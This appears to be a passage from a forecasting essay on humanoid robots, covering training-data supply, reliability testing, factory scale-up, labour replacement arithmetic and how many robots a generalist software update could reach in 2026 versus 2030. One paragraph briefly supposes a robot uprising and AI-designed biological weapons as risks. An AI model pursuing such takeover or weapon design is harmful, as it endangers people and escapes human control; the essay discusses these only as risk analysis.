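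One way round the lack of data is to buy robots mainly to make recordings. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). About 27% of them, or roughly 5,900 robots, went into data production and research, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). If half of those recorded for four hours a day on 250 days a year, they would produce about 3 million hours of data a year, six times what Generalist used to train GEN-1. That estimate is probably generous, because robots in research laboratories are switched off much of the time, and companies tend to keep their recordings private. Still, lack of data may hold robots back less in a few years than it does now. The speed of progress will also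 depend on how well developers combine such data with simulation, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026).

Physical trials are slow as well. A coding agent can often find out within seconds whether its program works, but a robot has to do the whole chore, and then someone has to reset the scene. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim of 99% reliability. At five minutes per trial, including the reset, that is 25 hours for one chore and 1,250 hours for fifty. Ten robots working day and night would need about five days, and the developer would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model. Simulation is faster, but Jang notes that simulators reproduce many real-world effects poorly.

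Failures also do more damage in the physical world. An AI mathematician can try a thousand approaches and discard 999, since only the proof that passes the check matters, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo it. In the 2023 post *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Newman cited self-driving cars as evidence that going from 99% of a job to 100% can take many years. He added that a 99% solution can already be useful if it fails gracefully.

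How much reliability customers need therefore depends on the job. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, because a badly folded shirt does little harm. Warehouse robots already succeed more than 99% of the time, but they work in buildings arranged around them. Pathak and the investor Stephanie Zhan expect robots to spread first in industry, then in hotels and hospitals, and last in private homes.

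AI can help with some of this work by writing control code, building simulated kitchens and looking for patterns in failed trials. This favours Newman's order, because a strong reasoning model speeds up robot development, while robots have so far done little to improve reasoning models. But AI can't shorten the time it takes to test a robot on a long physical chore, so Newman's "few years" may be too short if most of the remaining work is physical testing.

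Manufacturing has less effect on when the first reliable generalist robot exists than on when there are enough of them to change anything. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a basic humanoid needs six, so existing supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any.

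That is about 30 times 2025 production, so reducers are not holding manufacturers back yet. If demand jumped at the end of 2027 because robots had suddenly become able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They base this partly on wartime production. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. They assume ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, so very capable AI could make it faster.

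### Which jobs change first

If AGI came first, it would affect work on screens before most physical work. Programmers, translators and accountants would compete with software that a company can copy at once, while cleaners, movers and builders would be affected later. If reliable robots came first, they would affect warehouse staff and cleaners, while office workers would carry on much as before.

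Even with excellent robots, physical jobs would change more slowly, because somebody has to build each machine. Yann Rivière, one of the forecasters on the Metaculus page about labourers and movers, makes this point about replacing 7 million jobs. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, which is fast for today's robots, does 20 / 3 ≈ 6.7 hours' worth of human work a day. Replacing 7 million people who each work eight hours would take

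7,000,000 × 8 / 6.7 ≈ 8.4 million robots,

ignoring weekends. At a tenth of human speed it would take 28 million. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 1.2 million humanoids by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). If that is a yearly figure, the faster robots would take seven years to build at that rate and the slower ones 23. Other types of robot would do some of the work, and production would probably keep growing, so these times are more useful as a sense of scale than as predictions.

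Brooks expects both kinds of change to be slow. He argues that technologies such as electric lighting and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy, and he applies this to language models in offices as well as humanoids in factories. His examples are a good reason to expect slow change from robots, which need factories, spare parts and safety rules, but a weaker one for software that runs on computers people already own. More than a billion people were using AI within a few years of the first popular chatbots, though widespread use doesn't mean that economies have reorganised around it.

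The order also affects which dangers come first. Newman pointed out in a 2023 post that a few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon, while a robot uprising or a transformation of the whole economy would take many millions of AI systems, probably with bodies. If AGI comes first, it will depend on people for physical work for a time. That would limit some risks, but not the danger from an AI-designed weapon that a person is willing to build.

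### How many robots a software update could reach

If reliable control software appeared tomorrow, it could improve only the robots that already exist. Counts of humanoids vary widely, partly because some include robots on wheels. Unitree, which makes mostly legged robots, has criticised its rival AgiBot for counting wheeled ones.

| Who counted | What they counted | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | Sales for industrial and professional use, 2025 | About 7,000 |
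| Denain and Rivière | World production, 2025 | About 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | World shipments, first half of 2026 | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | World shipments, first half of 2026 | More than 22,000 |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | Shipments from China, first half of 2026 | More than 40,000 |

The figure of 19,100 comes from An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026), and 廖 (2026) reports the Chinese figure in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Few of these machines do useful work without help. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the federation's figures include robots that companies bought to generate data, and the federation says most current uses are specialised and often need a person at the controls.

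Suppose a developer releases software at the end of 2026 that turns any suitable humanoid into a reliable generalist. The following estimate shows how much difference this would make.

Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026. Production was about 16,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year, which implies about 4,000 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2023. The total stock is therefore about

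50,000 + 16,000 + 4,000 + 1,000 = 71,000.

Assume that half of these robots still work and have good enough hands, sensors and computers, that every owner installs the update, and that each robot works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed. The share of suitable robots is a guess, and the result is proportional to it.

Suppose the same software appears at the end of 2030 instead. Smart Analytics Global forecasts shipments of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, while Bank of America forecasts 90,000 and 1.2 million. If shipments grow by a constant percentage each year from 2026 to 2030 and no robots wear out, there will be between 1.15 and 2.44 million robots at the end of 2030.

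| | Software arrives at the end of 2026 | Software arrives at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids built so far | 71,000 | 1.15–2.44 million |
| Suitable for the update | About 35,000 | 580,000–1.2 million |
| Equivalent full-time workers | About 30,000 | 480,000–1 million |

An update today would add about as much labour as one very large company employs. Even if production stayed at 50,000 robots a year, factories would need less than nine months to build as many robots as the update had reached, provided that all the new ones were suitable. By 2030 an update could add 16 to 34 times as much labour as one today. If AGI arrives soon, there will be few capable robots and it will have to wait for factories to build more, but if it arrives after a long period of useful but limited robots, it could start with a large fleet.

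The estimated number of humanoids could be too low or too high. The Chinese count would nearly double this year's figure, but some robots built to dance at trade fairs may have no useful hands. Trade policy could also spread the robots unevenly. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, so an American AI company could have excellent software but relatively few robots to run it on.

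Sending the software to the robots would take hours or days. Adapting and testing it would take longer, because current models usually need recordings from each type of body they control. But AgiBot and Unitree together made about three quarters of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted, so a developer who supported a few of their designs could reach much of the world's stock. Careful owners would still want to run their own trials, which would take about 25 hours per chore.

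Other kinds of robot could add to the total. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). If only 1% of them could run the new software, that would add 50,000 robots, more than all the suitable humanoids today. But most industrial robots are fixed in place and have a gripper made for a particular part, and many would need cameras and a faster computer to run the software. Their owners would also have little reason to replace a program that already works. Companies make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners without arms, so new software would not enable them to handle objects.
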